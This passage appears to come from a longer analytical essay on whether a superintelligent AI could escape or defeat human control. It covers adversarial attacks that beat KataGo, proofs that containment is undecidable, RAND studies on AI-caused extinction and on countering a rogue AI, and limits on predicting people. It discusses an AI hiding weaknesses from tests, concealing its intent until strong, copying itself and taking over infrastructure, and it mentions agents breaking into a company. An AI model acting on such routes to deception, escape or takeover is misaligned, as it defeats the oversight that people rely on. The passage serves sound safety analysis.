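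The value of an advantage in resources also depends on who is using it. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight is worth around 1,000 rating points to an international master, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800, and only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon blunder a piece. Humanity's resources would likewise be less useful if, as Kokotajlo warned, people did not act as one side.

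The most serious objection to Hoel is that he chooses the starting conditions. His machine is alone, has almost nothing, and is known to everyone as an enemy. titotal imagines a similar situation, in which people catch a hostile AI early, while it still relies on them for electricity and servers. He points out that the AI would find it hard to think its way out of a missile strike on its building. But a commenter replied that a capable machine would not reveal itself at its weakest moment, and that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence. On LessWrong's copy of *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, another commenter noted that chess has no real equivalent of moves outside the game, such as overpowering the opponent or the judges.

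People might also give up their advantage voluntarily. One of Hoel's readers thought it more likely that humanity would gradually hand over its decisions to AI systems because they made better ones. By the time anyone objected, the AI systems would control most of the resources. The odds games suggest that people can do a lot to keep control without matching a machine's intelligence, provided they hold on to the resources it needs and leave themselves time to react. titotal adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might defeat a more intelligent rogue one if it had enough resources.

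### A beginner that beats the champion

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture an opponent's stones by surrounding them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in four games out of five, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points. The free program KataGo, published in 2019, later became far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo without learning to play Go well.

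KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the adversary, against copies of KataGo that did not learn from the games. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network rather than its own to predict KataGo's likely moves. The researchers could run that network on any position as often as they liked, but they did not use its internal numbers. Since the adversary started by playing at random, they first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

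The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed while it was behind, apparently because it misjudged the position. The adversary won 99.9% of these games, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost every game.

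They repeated the training against the corrected KataGo and got a different attack. The new adversary places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds and captures the ring, which decides the game. For most of a typical game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting well above the best human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps, which would take a good home computer more than an hour per move. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion steps on each of five positions picked from games it had lost, it chose a losing move every time.

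Yet the adversary was a bad player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server. A novice can beat the adversary, the adversary can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat every professional. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they rank all players on a single scale. A rating based on the adversary's games against people would have given it practically no chance against KataGo.

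People could use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server. He also won after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Here the person gave the odds, not the program as in the chess games. Others used the same attack against several other leading programs.

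### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But when Wang and colleagues trained it further against the new version, it used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three kinds of defence in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One was the developers' own method, which had trained KataGo against the attack for over a year. A newly trained adversary still beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another adversary used a new trick to beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 steps per move. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions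 then stopped KataGo from recovering.

For the next defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained until it could win again or reached a limit on computing power. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. The researchers also trained a new adversary with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made attacks considerably harder.

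Finally, they replaced the type of neural network in case its design was to blame. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an adversary that used a ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is at fault, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore positions that both copies misjudge. Joshi suggests that search-contempt might help, since it steers practice games towards positions that the network evaluates badly, but he did not test it against the Go attacks.

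### What beat the machine

The attackers found KataGo's weakness by playing against it and keeping what worked, without a theory of human thought or much of a theory of KataGo. They looked inside the network only afterwards, and found a few components that responded differently to rings. Pelrine had to understand the trap, but not why people can anticipate it and KataGo cannot. The result is a counterexample to the prerequisite claim for Go, because people beat a program far better than they are without first understanding the human mind, but it is not a counterexample for superintelligence.

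Go players had studied and played against KataGo for years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in this way. Another program found the attack, though it played like a beginner. This is some evidence that people could use weaker AI systems to find faults in stronger ones.

One objection is that KataGo did not learn during the attack, and the researchers could query it without limit. A superintelligence might notice that it had lost the same way twice and change how it played. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence in which the program keeps updating while its attackers are still learning. Their arms race tested this only partially, because KataGo stayed fixed while each new adversary trained. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to attack.

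Many AI models stay fixed after training, and their developers can run them as often as they like. A developer therefore has the same kind of access to its own model that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo, and could use it to search for weaknesses, at least until the model escapes or someone steals it. A system that recognised the tests might hide its weaknesses, which KataGo could not do.

KataGo also had to accept every challenge, take turns and act only through moves on the board. The adversary lost many games while it was learning, and those losses used up only computing time. People who tried out attacks on a hostile superintelligence might not survive the first failure, so they would have to make their failed attempts beforehand, against copies that they could still switch off.

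## The proof that containment cannot be guaranteed

Testing a dangerous system is risky even in a laboratory, so developers would prefer to learn from its code whether it will do harm. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. The revised journal version (2021) has the same proof, which builds on Alan Turing's work from the 1930s on whether programs stop.

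### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a given program will do. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. It passes 4 (2 + 2), 6 (3 + 3) and 8 (3 + 5), and stops if it ever finds an exception. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that there are no exceptions. Mathematicians know of none below 4 × 10^18. Anyone who could tell whether this short program stops could settle the conjecture.

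The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and determines, in finite time, whether the program will stop. Turing proved that there is no such procedure. Suppose there were one, H. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. G then runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When G receives its own code, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about G. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if, as here, no procedure answers every case correctly.

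### From stopping to harming

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker, Harm(R, D), that takes a program R and its input D and always determines whether running R on D would harm people. They assume that someone has already defined harm perfectly in a programming language. The proof has five steps.

1. Suppose that Harm exists and is never wrong.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, where it cannot affect anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something harmful.
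3. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that T runs forever.
5. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can, so Harm does not exist.

If T is the Goldbach program, for example, a correct verdict of "harmless" would prove the conjecture.

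The paper calls a superintelligence containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to compute Harm, so the paper concludes that containment is impossible. The proof does not rule out sealing a machine in a room for good, which would not count as containment under this definition because it would also block harmless actions.

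Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine can simulate any program and has at least one harmful action available. Such a machine could run HaltHarm, but that does not mean it would. An ordinary laptop with enough memory can also run any program, yet its owner can lock it so that it runs only a calculator.

### Recognising a superintelligence

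The paper's second result uses a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property depends only on what a program computes, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that property. Alfonseca and colleagues say that displaying superintelligence is such a property, and conclude that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

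Rice's theorem does rule out a procedure that reads any program's code and always determines whether it would ever display superintelligence. A program might run the Goldbach search first and start behaving intelligently only if the search ended. But people can also assess a program's ability by running it. A tester can find out in at most 100 hours whether a program solves 90 out of 100 set problems when given an hour for each. Tests can miss abilities that a system hides, but that would be a problem even without the theorem.

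### What the proof leaves open

The proof establishes that no single procedure is right about every program and input, but it doesn't rule out checking a particular program. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", very simple computers that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The best one known with five internal states writes 4,098 symbols and stops after 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared, nobody had proved that it was the best possible, because about 40 other machines had not been successfully analyzed. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, completed the proof in 2024. No one method will work for machines of every size, however, because the general problem is undecidable.

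The 2021 version concedes, as the 2016 one does not, that in the best case people would have to accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. Even this is too pessimistic if the checker may reject harmless programs. A checker that approves only programs it can prove safe never approves a harmful one, though it will reject some safe ones. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only those it can prove safe.

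The share of safe programs that such caution rejects depends on the programs. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. His cautious methods certified 98.2% of them as safe and were never wrong. A cruder rule, which approved a program only if it contained no forbidden action, rejected a larger share of safe programs as programs grew. In another set of small models, it approved 71.9% of the safe ones with three states but only 47.3% of those with five.

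### Building programs that people can check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check arbitrary AI systems. They argue that developers should instead design systems they can prove safe. Developers would start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

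A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always stops. If the input has L bits, a tester could in principle try all 2^L possibilities, but even 1,000 bits would require about 10^301 runs. Melo and colleagues prefer to add a second program, the judge, which checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The whole system then never produces an output the judge rejects, even if nobody understands the network.

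This guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. The judge might have to assess a drug design or a long piece of software whose harmful effects would appear months later.

AI agents bring a further difficulty. An agent calls its model repeatedly, and each call can depend on the results of the last, so the process may never end even though every single call does. One remedy is a counter that forces the agent to stop. Another is to give it the goal

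U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that grows with running time t. Once the cost exceeds every possible reward, a system that maximises U does better by stopping. But this assumes that the system really pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which is one of the things in doubt. An external counter does not depend on the system's goals, provided that the system cannot tamper with it. Even then, the agent might send out a copy of itself before it stops.

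Alfonseca and colleagues had already rejected restricted programs. They wrote that existing methods of proving programs correct suit narrow tasks such as train scheduling, whereas a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change needs a general programming language and information about the whole world. People can still write provably harmless programs in a general language, but the open world is a much bigger problem, because a proof about how a machine affects people needs a mathematical description of those people and their surroundings.

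### Time limits and the replies of 2026

With a time limit, the question becomes whether a program will do harm within, say, an hour. Running the program for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where its actions have no outside effect, answers this. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in every case. A programmer can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any verdict that arrives with time to spare is wrong. He tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

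Such programs rarely occur by chance. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A test that monitored each program for at least 128 steps caught every one he could confirm was unsafe. However, a superintelligence that opposed its operators could design its programs to pass the test.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about them has a computable answer. But a computer with m bits of memory can be in 2^m different states, and no machine could ever work through the 2^1,000,000 states of a computer with a million bits. Melo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of steps to something like 2^80, which a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second could work through in two weeks.

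In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) apply the halting argument to AI agents that run other programs as tools. Their example is an agent that runs a tool and, if the tool finishes, runs a dangerous program, so the agent is safe only if the tool never stops. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no limit on time. They also find that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. But someone had to give the agent in their example access to the dangerous program, and the example does not show that every agent is impossible to check.

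Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues in a June preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He agrees that people can in principle check one fixed, finite system, but proves that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite systems. He argues that this matters even to a company that builds only one machine, because a machine that rewrites itself could turn into any of those systems. He also proves that no procedure can always tell in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after its next change.

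He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate, but his theorem does not prove this. Suppose each new version of a program can multiply longer numbers than the one before. Every version computes something new, yet a mathematician could prove in advance that none of them will ever do anything except multiply. No one knows whether such a proof is possible for a general AI, but the theorem does not rule it out.

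Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself need just as much checking. But Gumbau Mezquita overlooks how much easier it is to check a proof than to find one. In proof-carrying code, every program comes with a proof of its safety, which a short, simple checker verifies. The checker can be far less capable than the program's author. Melo and colleagues report that Omohundro, who suggested in 2007 that AIs could monitor other AIs, has since argued with the physicist Max Tegmark that provably safe systems are the only way to control a general AI. The hard part is stating precisely what the proof has to show.

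### A limit that has nothing to do with the mind

The halting argument does not depend on how people think. In the proof, harming people is only an action that a program may or may not perform, and ringing a bell would work equally well. A complete theory of the brain might help someone define harm, but the proof already assumes a perfect definition, so the theory would not remove the limit. The result therefore does not support the claim that controlling superintelligent systems requires understanding human cognition.

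People would not escape the limit by doing the checking themselves. Turing wrote that a man with paper, pencil and eraser who follows strict rules is in effect a universal machine, one that can carry out any program. A person who checks by rules can therefore do no better than a computer. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human understanding goes beyond computation. If he were right, the theorem would still hold for programs, and a person who could somehow judge every program would not need to know how they did it.

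People do have a role in a related result from *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025). The paper considers an AI system that may answer "don't know" but never makes a false claim, and that people trust to be accurate. A program can run this system on the program's own code to predict whether it will stop, then loop forever if the answer is "stops" and stop otherwise. Both "stops" and "runs forever" would be false, so the system has to answer "don't know", and the program stops. A person who trusts the system can work this out by logic alone, although the system itself cannot say so without being wrong.

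### Broader claims that control is impossible

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy draws a much wider conclusion. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humanity cannot stay safely and fully in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He adds three premises that are not in the halting argument.

Yampolskiy starts with the burden of proof. He argues that computer scientists normally show that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has shown this for AI control. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. Yampolskiy acknowledges that nobody knows the status of the problem with any confidence. He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that an impossibility claim covers every method anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it.

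Yampolskiy then studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also control anything weaker. But even if nobody could control the worst case, people might still control a system that was not allowed to rewrite itself. He expects that advancing technology will eventually force people to face the worst case, but this is a forecast about what they will choose to build.

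His third premise is that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when human existence is at stake. Small risks do add up. A 0.1% chance of extinction every year amounts to about 63% over a thousand years. But if the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%. Imperfect safety can therefore be very valuable if people keep improving it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre has compared a person trying to control a superintelligence to a fern trying to control General Motors. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls superintelligent systems inherently uncontrollable, citing their advantages over people in speed, memory and coordination. He asks, "how can we control something that we can neither understand nor predict?"

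General Motors shareholders do not understand most of what happens in the company's factories, yet they can replace its board. This shows that control is possible without detailed understanding, but not that people could control a superintelligence, because shareholders have help from laws and human managers. Detailed prediction is not always necessary either. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. But an operator may need to know only that a system will stay within certain limits, not which action it will choose.

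Speed is a more serious difficulty. If a machine thinks a hundred times faster than its overseers, an hour's discussion among them gives it more than four days' worth of thinking. But Aguirre's own proposals would reduce this advantage. He wants governments to cap the computing power that AI systems may use, partly so that they cannot run too fast, and to enforce the caps through the few companies that make the specialised chips. He would also keep any system from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He leaves open building more powerful systems later, once people have the scientific understanding of AI systems and the institutions to do it safely. At present, he considers the inner workings of these systems almost as hard to read as thoughts in a living brain.

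## RAND's studies of extinction and of stopping a rogue AI

An AI whose code nobody could check would still need electricity, computers and a way to affect people who resisted it. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published three studies in 2025 on this physical side of the problem. The first is about whether an AI could kill everyone. The second is about how the United States might stop an AI that had spread around the world, and the third is about what officials would want to know during such an attack. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on all three.

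### What it would take to kill everyone

Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Vermeer describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

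The RAND team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that an AI probably could not cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

The RAND team judged disease a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 people out of eight billion, a disaster would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The team thought engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to kill them another way.

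Ordinary global warming would not cause human extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. Much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organise their production on an industrial scale and evade international monitoring.

The hypothesis therefore did not fully hold. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, but that it is not absurd to say AI could do it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) adds that an AI could cause considerable devastation well short of extinction if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

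The team also identified four things an AI would need, and concluded that the attempt would fail if any were missing.

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep working after the people who maintained it were gone, because the collapse of society would still leave survivors.

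The first requirement, that the machine intend to cause extinction, is doubtful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine to take the resources people live on, which could kill everyone without the machine intending it. Vermeer says that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of a designed disease, but a machine that covered the world's farmland with power stations could cause extinction when its only aim was to generate electricity.

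Persuasion is the one item on the list that directly involves the human mind, and it depends on how well a machine can predict and influence people. Vermeer recommends precautions that do not depend on that ability: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. All of these would also help against human attackers. He also supports AI safety research but opposes halting AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits.

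### Survival without control

The invincibility claim could be true if the machine was in control and nobody died. Evidence that people would be hard to exterminate is therefore not evidence that they would keep control.

People often blur this distinction when they estimate the chance of "doom". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such estimates mean extinction, which is the only outcome RAND's first study covers, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

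In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects that loss of control is what matters. An AI that ruled the world could order some people to kill others, or get a small group to make weapons under a false pretext. It would also have no reason to hurry, because it could have billions of years to carry out its plan.

This is a good reply to anyone who finds the RAND study reassuring. A machine with a decisive strategic advantage would already control the physical systems on RAND's list, and it could command people instead of persuading them. But the argument depends on the assumption that the machine has won and that nobody will ever overthrow it. Until it could maintain its own power stations and computers, it would depend on the people it ruled, who could stop working.

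### Three ways to fight an AI that has spread

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines how to respond to a rogue AI that has spread across the world or is about to. A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways that its developers and users did not intend. The AI in this scenario poses an imminent and catastrophic danger and may be able to survive without human maintainers, an ability that was one of the four hard requirements in the extinction study. Vermeer considers only responses that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

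One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines. Nobody knows how much damage it would do, and Vermeer sees no way to find out without setting off a weapon. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would strongly affect only a limited area, and Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 of them to cover a tenth of the world's land.

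The explosions would look like the start of a nuclear war to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulses could also cripple the electricity and communications that people needed to fight the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, it might recover before people did. Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable. If people knew which data centres were running the AI, they would do better to cut the power to them.

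A second response is to shut down the internet so that the AI cannot copy itself to more machines or coordinate its existing copies. Vermeer examines three ways of doing this.

The internet consists of many thousands of networks, which announce to one another the addresses they can reach. If the largest networks all withdrew these announcements, most of the internet would become unreachable. But most of those networks are probably based outside the United States, and the US government would need to control nearly all of them at once. A capable AI might also set up new routes through machines it already controlled.

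The system that turns website names into numerical addresses is easier to attack. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine headquartered in the United States and three in allied countries. However, many other servers keep copies of the information, so most look-ups would probably work for about a day after the root servers went down. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and never need to look up a name.

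Finally, people could disconnect the cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would still carry some. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine, and organise this without the internet while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to function.

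Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are more promising, though nobody has built them. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. Another kind, a "hunter/killer" AI, would search for the rogue AI and delete it. But the hunter might need as much independence as the rogue AI to win, so people could lose control of it too. However, the hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could.

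Using several methods together would improve the odds. If three independent methods each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 49%. In practice, the methods would interfere with one another. An internet shutdown would stop the AI tools used to hunt the rogue AI from spreading, and electromagnetic pulses could destroy the computers those tools ran on. Vermeer suggests deploying the AI tools first, then restricting the internet, and keeping the pulses as a last resort. He warns that even this combination might fail.

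He concludes that people must prevent such a crisis, because they may have no effective way to end one. His paper is weaker evidence that a rogue AI would be invincible than it might seem, because he left out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and assumed that the United States had not prepared a joint response with other countries. He expects that planning beforehand would create other options.

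### Why officials wanted to know who was responsible

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe Robot Insurgency, an exercise they ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The four groups had 50 players in total: 17 current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and 33 analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Each group played the president's senior national security advisers in a two-hour meeting.

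At the start, the players learned that a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks in other countries. Nobody knew who was behind it. The players had to advise the president on whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. The story then moved forward a week, and the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents' motives were unknown. They were still spreading and had begun to take over factories.

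In all four runs, the players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that might include China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess could do great harm.

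The players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres the attackers might have reached, and preparing to disable dangerous robots. To find the culprit faster, they wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly, perhaps with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. They also wanted a private channel to China set up before a crisis began.

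The exercise shows what experienced people might ask for, but not how well any of it would work. RAND wrote the scenario so that the players did not know who was responsible and the AI had already spread widely. A different scenario might have produced different priorities.

Two of the players' requests concerned minds. In two of the runs, they wanted to know how the public would react, both to prevent panic and because some people might start smashing machines. Some players thought the government should encourage the smashing, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. A model that predicted public behaviour would help, even without an understanding of the mechanisms behind it. The players also wanted to understand the "psychology" of the AI, which had not communicated with anyone. Knowledge of human psychology might mislead them, since an AI's goals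 could be very unlike a person's.

### The last community and the last copy

The two RAND papers that Vermeer led conclude that it would be very hard for a machine to kill everyone and for people to get rid of a machine that had spread widely. Both tasks are hard because the attacker has to find every survivor.

If 1,000 isolated communities each have an independent 1% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. By the same calculation, people who have a 99% chance of finding each of 1,000 copies of an AI would almost certainly miss at least one.

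The chances are not independent. A machine could learn from each community it attacked, and identical copies of an AI may share a weakness, as every copy of the Go program KataGo did. A tool that worked against one copy might work against all of them. The AI could try to avoid this by changing its copies, but the changes might also alter their goals and turn them against one another.

A few thousand human survivors could live by farming and take centuries to rebuild their numbers. A surviving AI can copy itself quickly, but only onto working computers with electricity, and far fewer computers can run a large model than can store one. If electricity failed everywhere, a stored copy could do nothing until someone or something restored power.

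The chance of stopping an AI therefore depends heavily on how early people act. Suppose that an AI starts as one copy, that the number of copies doubles every hour, and that people can shut down 1,000 copies an hour. People could stop it in the first few hours. After ten hours there would be 1,024 copies, and more would appear in the next hour than people could shut down. Real copies would not multiply so regularly, but any such process has a point after which the responders fall behind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and people found and contained them.

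That case is much less severe than the one Vermeer imagines. An AI that people can still catch at an early stage is not invincible, but they have to notice it in time.

### Strategies that nobody has listed

RAND's extinction team examined three ways of killing everyone, but a superintelligence might think of a fourth that people cannot foresee. The team's method is therefore better for finding dangers than for ruling them out.

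The usual reply is that physical limits constrain any strategist, however intelligent. The team's conclusion about nuclear war depends partly on the number of warheads and the amount of farmland, and a machine cannot change either through intelligence alone. It could build more weapons, but that would take materials and time, and people might notice. Similarly, a computer cannot run without power, however good its plan is.

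This reply is most convincing when someone can count the resource a plan requires. It is less convincing about inventions, because physics allows more than engineers can currently build. Bacteria can copy themselves in less than an hour, so no physical law forbids the self-copying factories in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, even if Kraus is right that they would be hard to invent. Physical limits therefore rule out some routes to domination, but they don't show that every route is closed.

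Vermeer's second paper has the same weakness in reverse, because people may come up with better countermeasures than the three in which he finds serious faults. He calls for research to find them. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* discusses another RAND paper, which gives an optimistic assessment of whether practical safeguards could protect American infrastructure against attacks by a superintelligence. Such safeguards would block attacks even if the superintelligence had already escaped. They would also work against a criminal, a hostile state or a company that used a superintelligence to seize power. But they would have to stop attacks that nobody had foreseen, so doubts about RAND's list of ways to kill people also apply to lists of safeguards.

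A cleverer machine would probably find more of the unlisted strategies than people would. But people can act first, since they design the robots, power stations and networks that it would have to use. Some players in Robot Insurgency suggested building physical shutdown switches into machines, because software switches might fail once an AI had taken over. A switch that physically cuts a robot's power would work however good the robot's software was, provided that someone could reach the switch. A switch that officials could operate from a distance would be far more practical in a crisis, but the AI might learn to use it too.

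## How far a machine can predict and persuade people

A shutdown switch is useless if a machine can talk people out of using it. RAND's team studying extinction risk thought that an AI would need to persuade people to help it. The claim that a superintelligent system must understand humans to prevail over them is most plausible for plans like these, which need people's cooperation.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

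In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could see the future as clearly as the past. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even a superintelligence could not do this, because some systems are chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties about their present state grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. Beyond about ten days, historical averages predict the weather in a place better than a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does.

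In an essay for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson use a simplified game of pinball to show how chaos limits skill. Three disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board. The gap L between any two disks is 5 cm, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing among them.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets its surface at an angle that is off by at least d/R. A bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is off by at least 2d/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, its position is off by at least

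L × 2d/R = 5 × 2d/2 = 5d.

The error therefore grows about fivefold with every bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, 10^(−10) m, has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. Although the rules of the game are simple, more intelligence would not improve the prediction much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain the more precisely its position is fixed.

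Better instruments would help only a little. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can follow it for about three bounces. Measuring the position a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces.

### From pinball to brains

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) extends the argument to people. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and the networks in sense organs can all behave chaotically under some conditions. When they do, an error typically grows about 2.7-fold in less than a second. AI Impacts concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the chaotic parts of the original within about a second.

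If so, a machine could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of sentences on a simulation of their brain and picking the one that worked. AI Impacts suggests that the best possible forecasts of a person may come from rough methods, such as imagining oneself in their place. It also proposes checking how successful the most skilled human brainwashers have been, since a superintelligence might not be able to do much better, but it had not done so.

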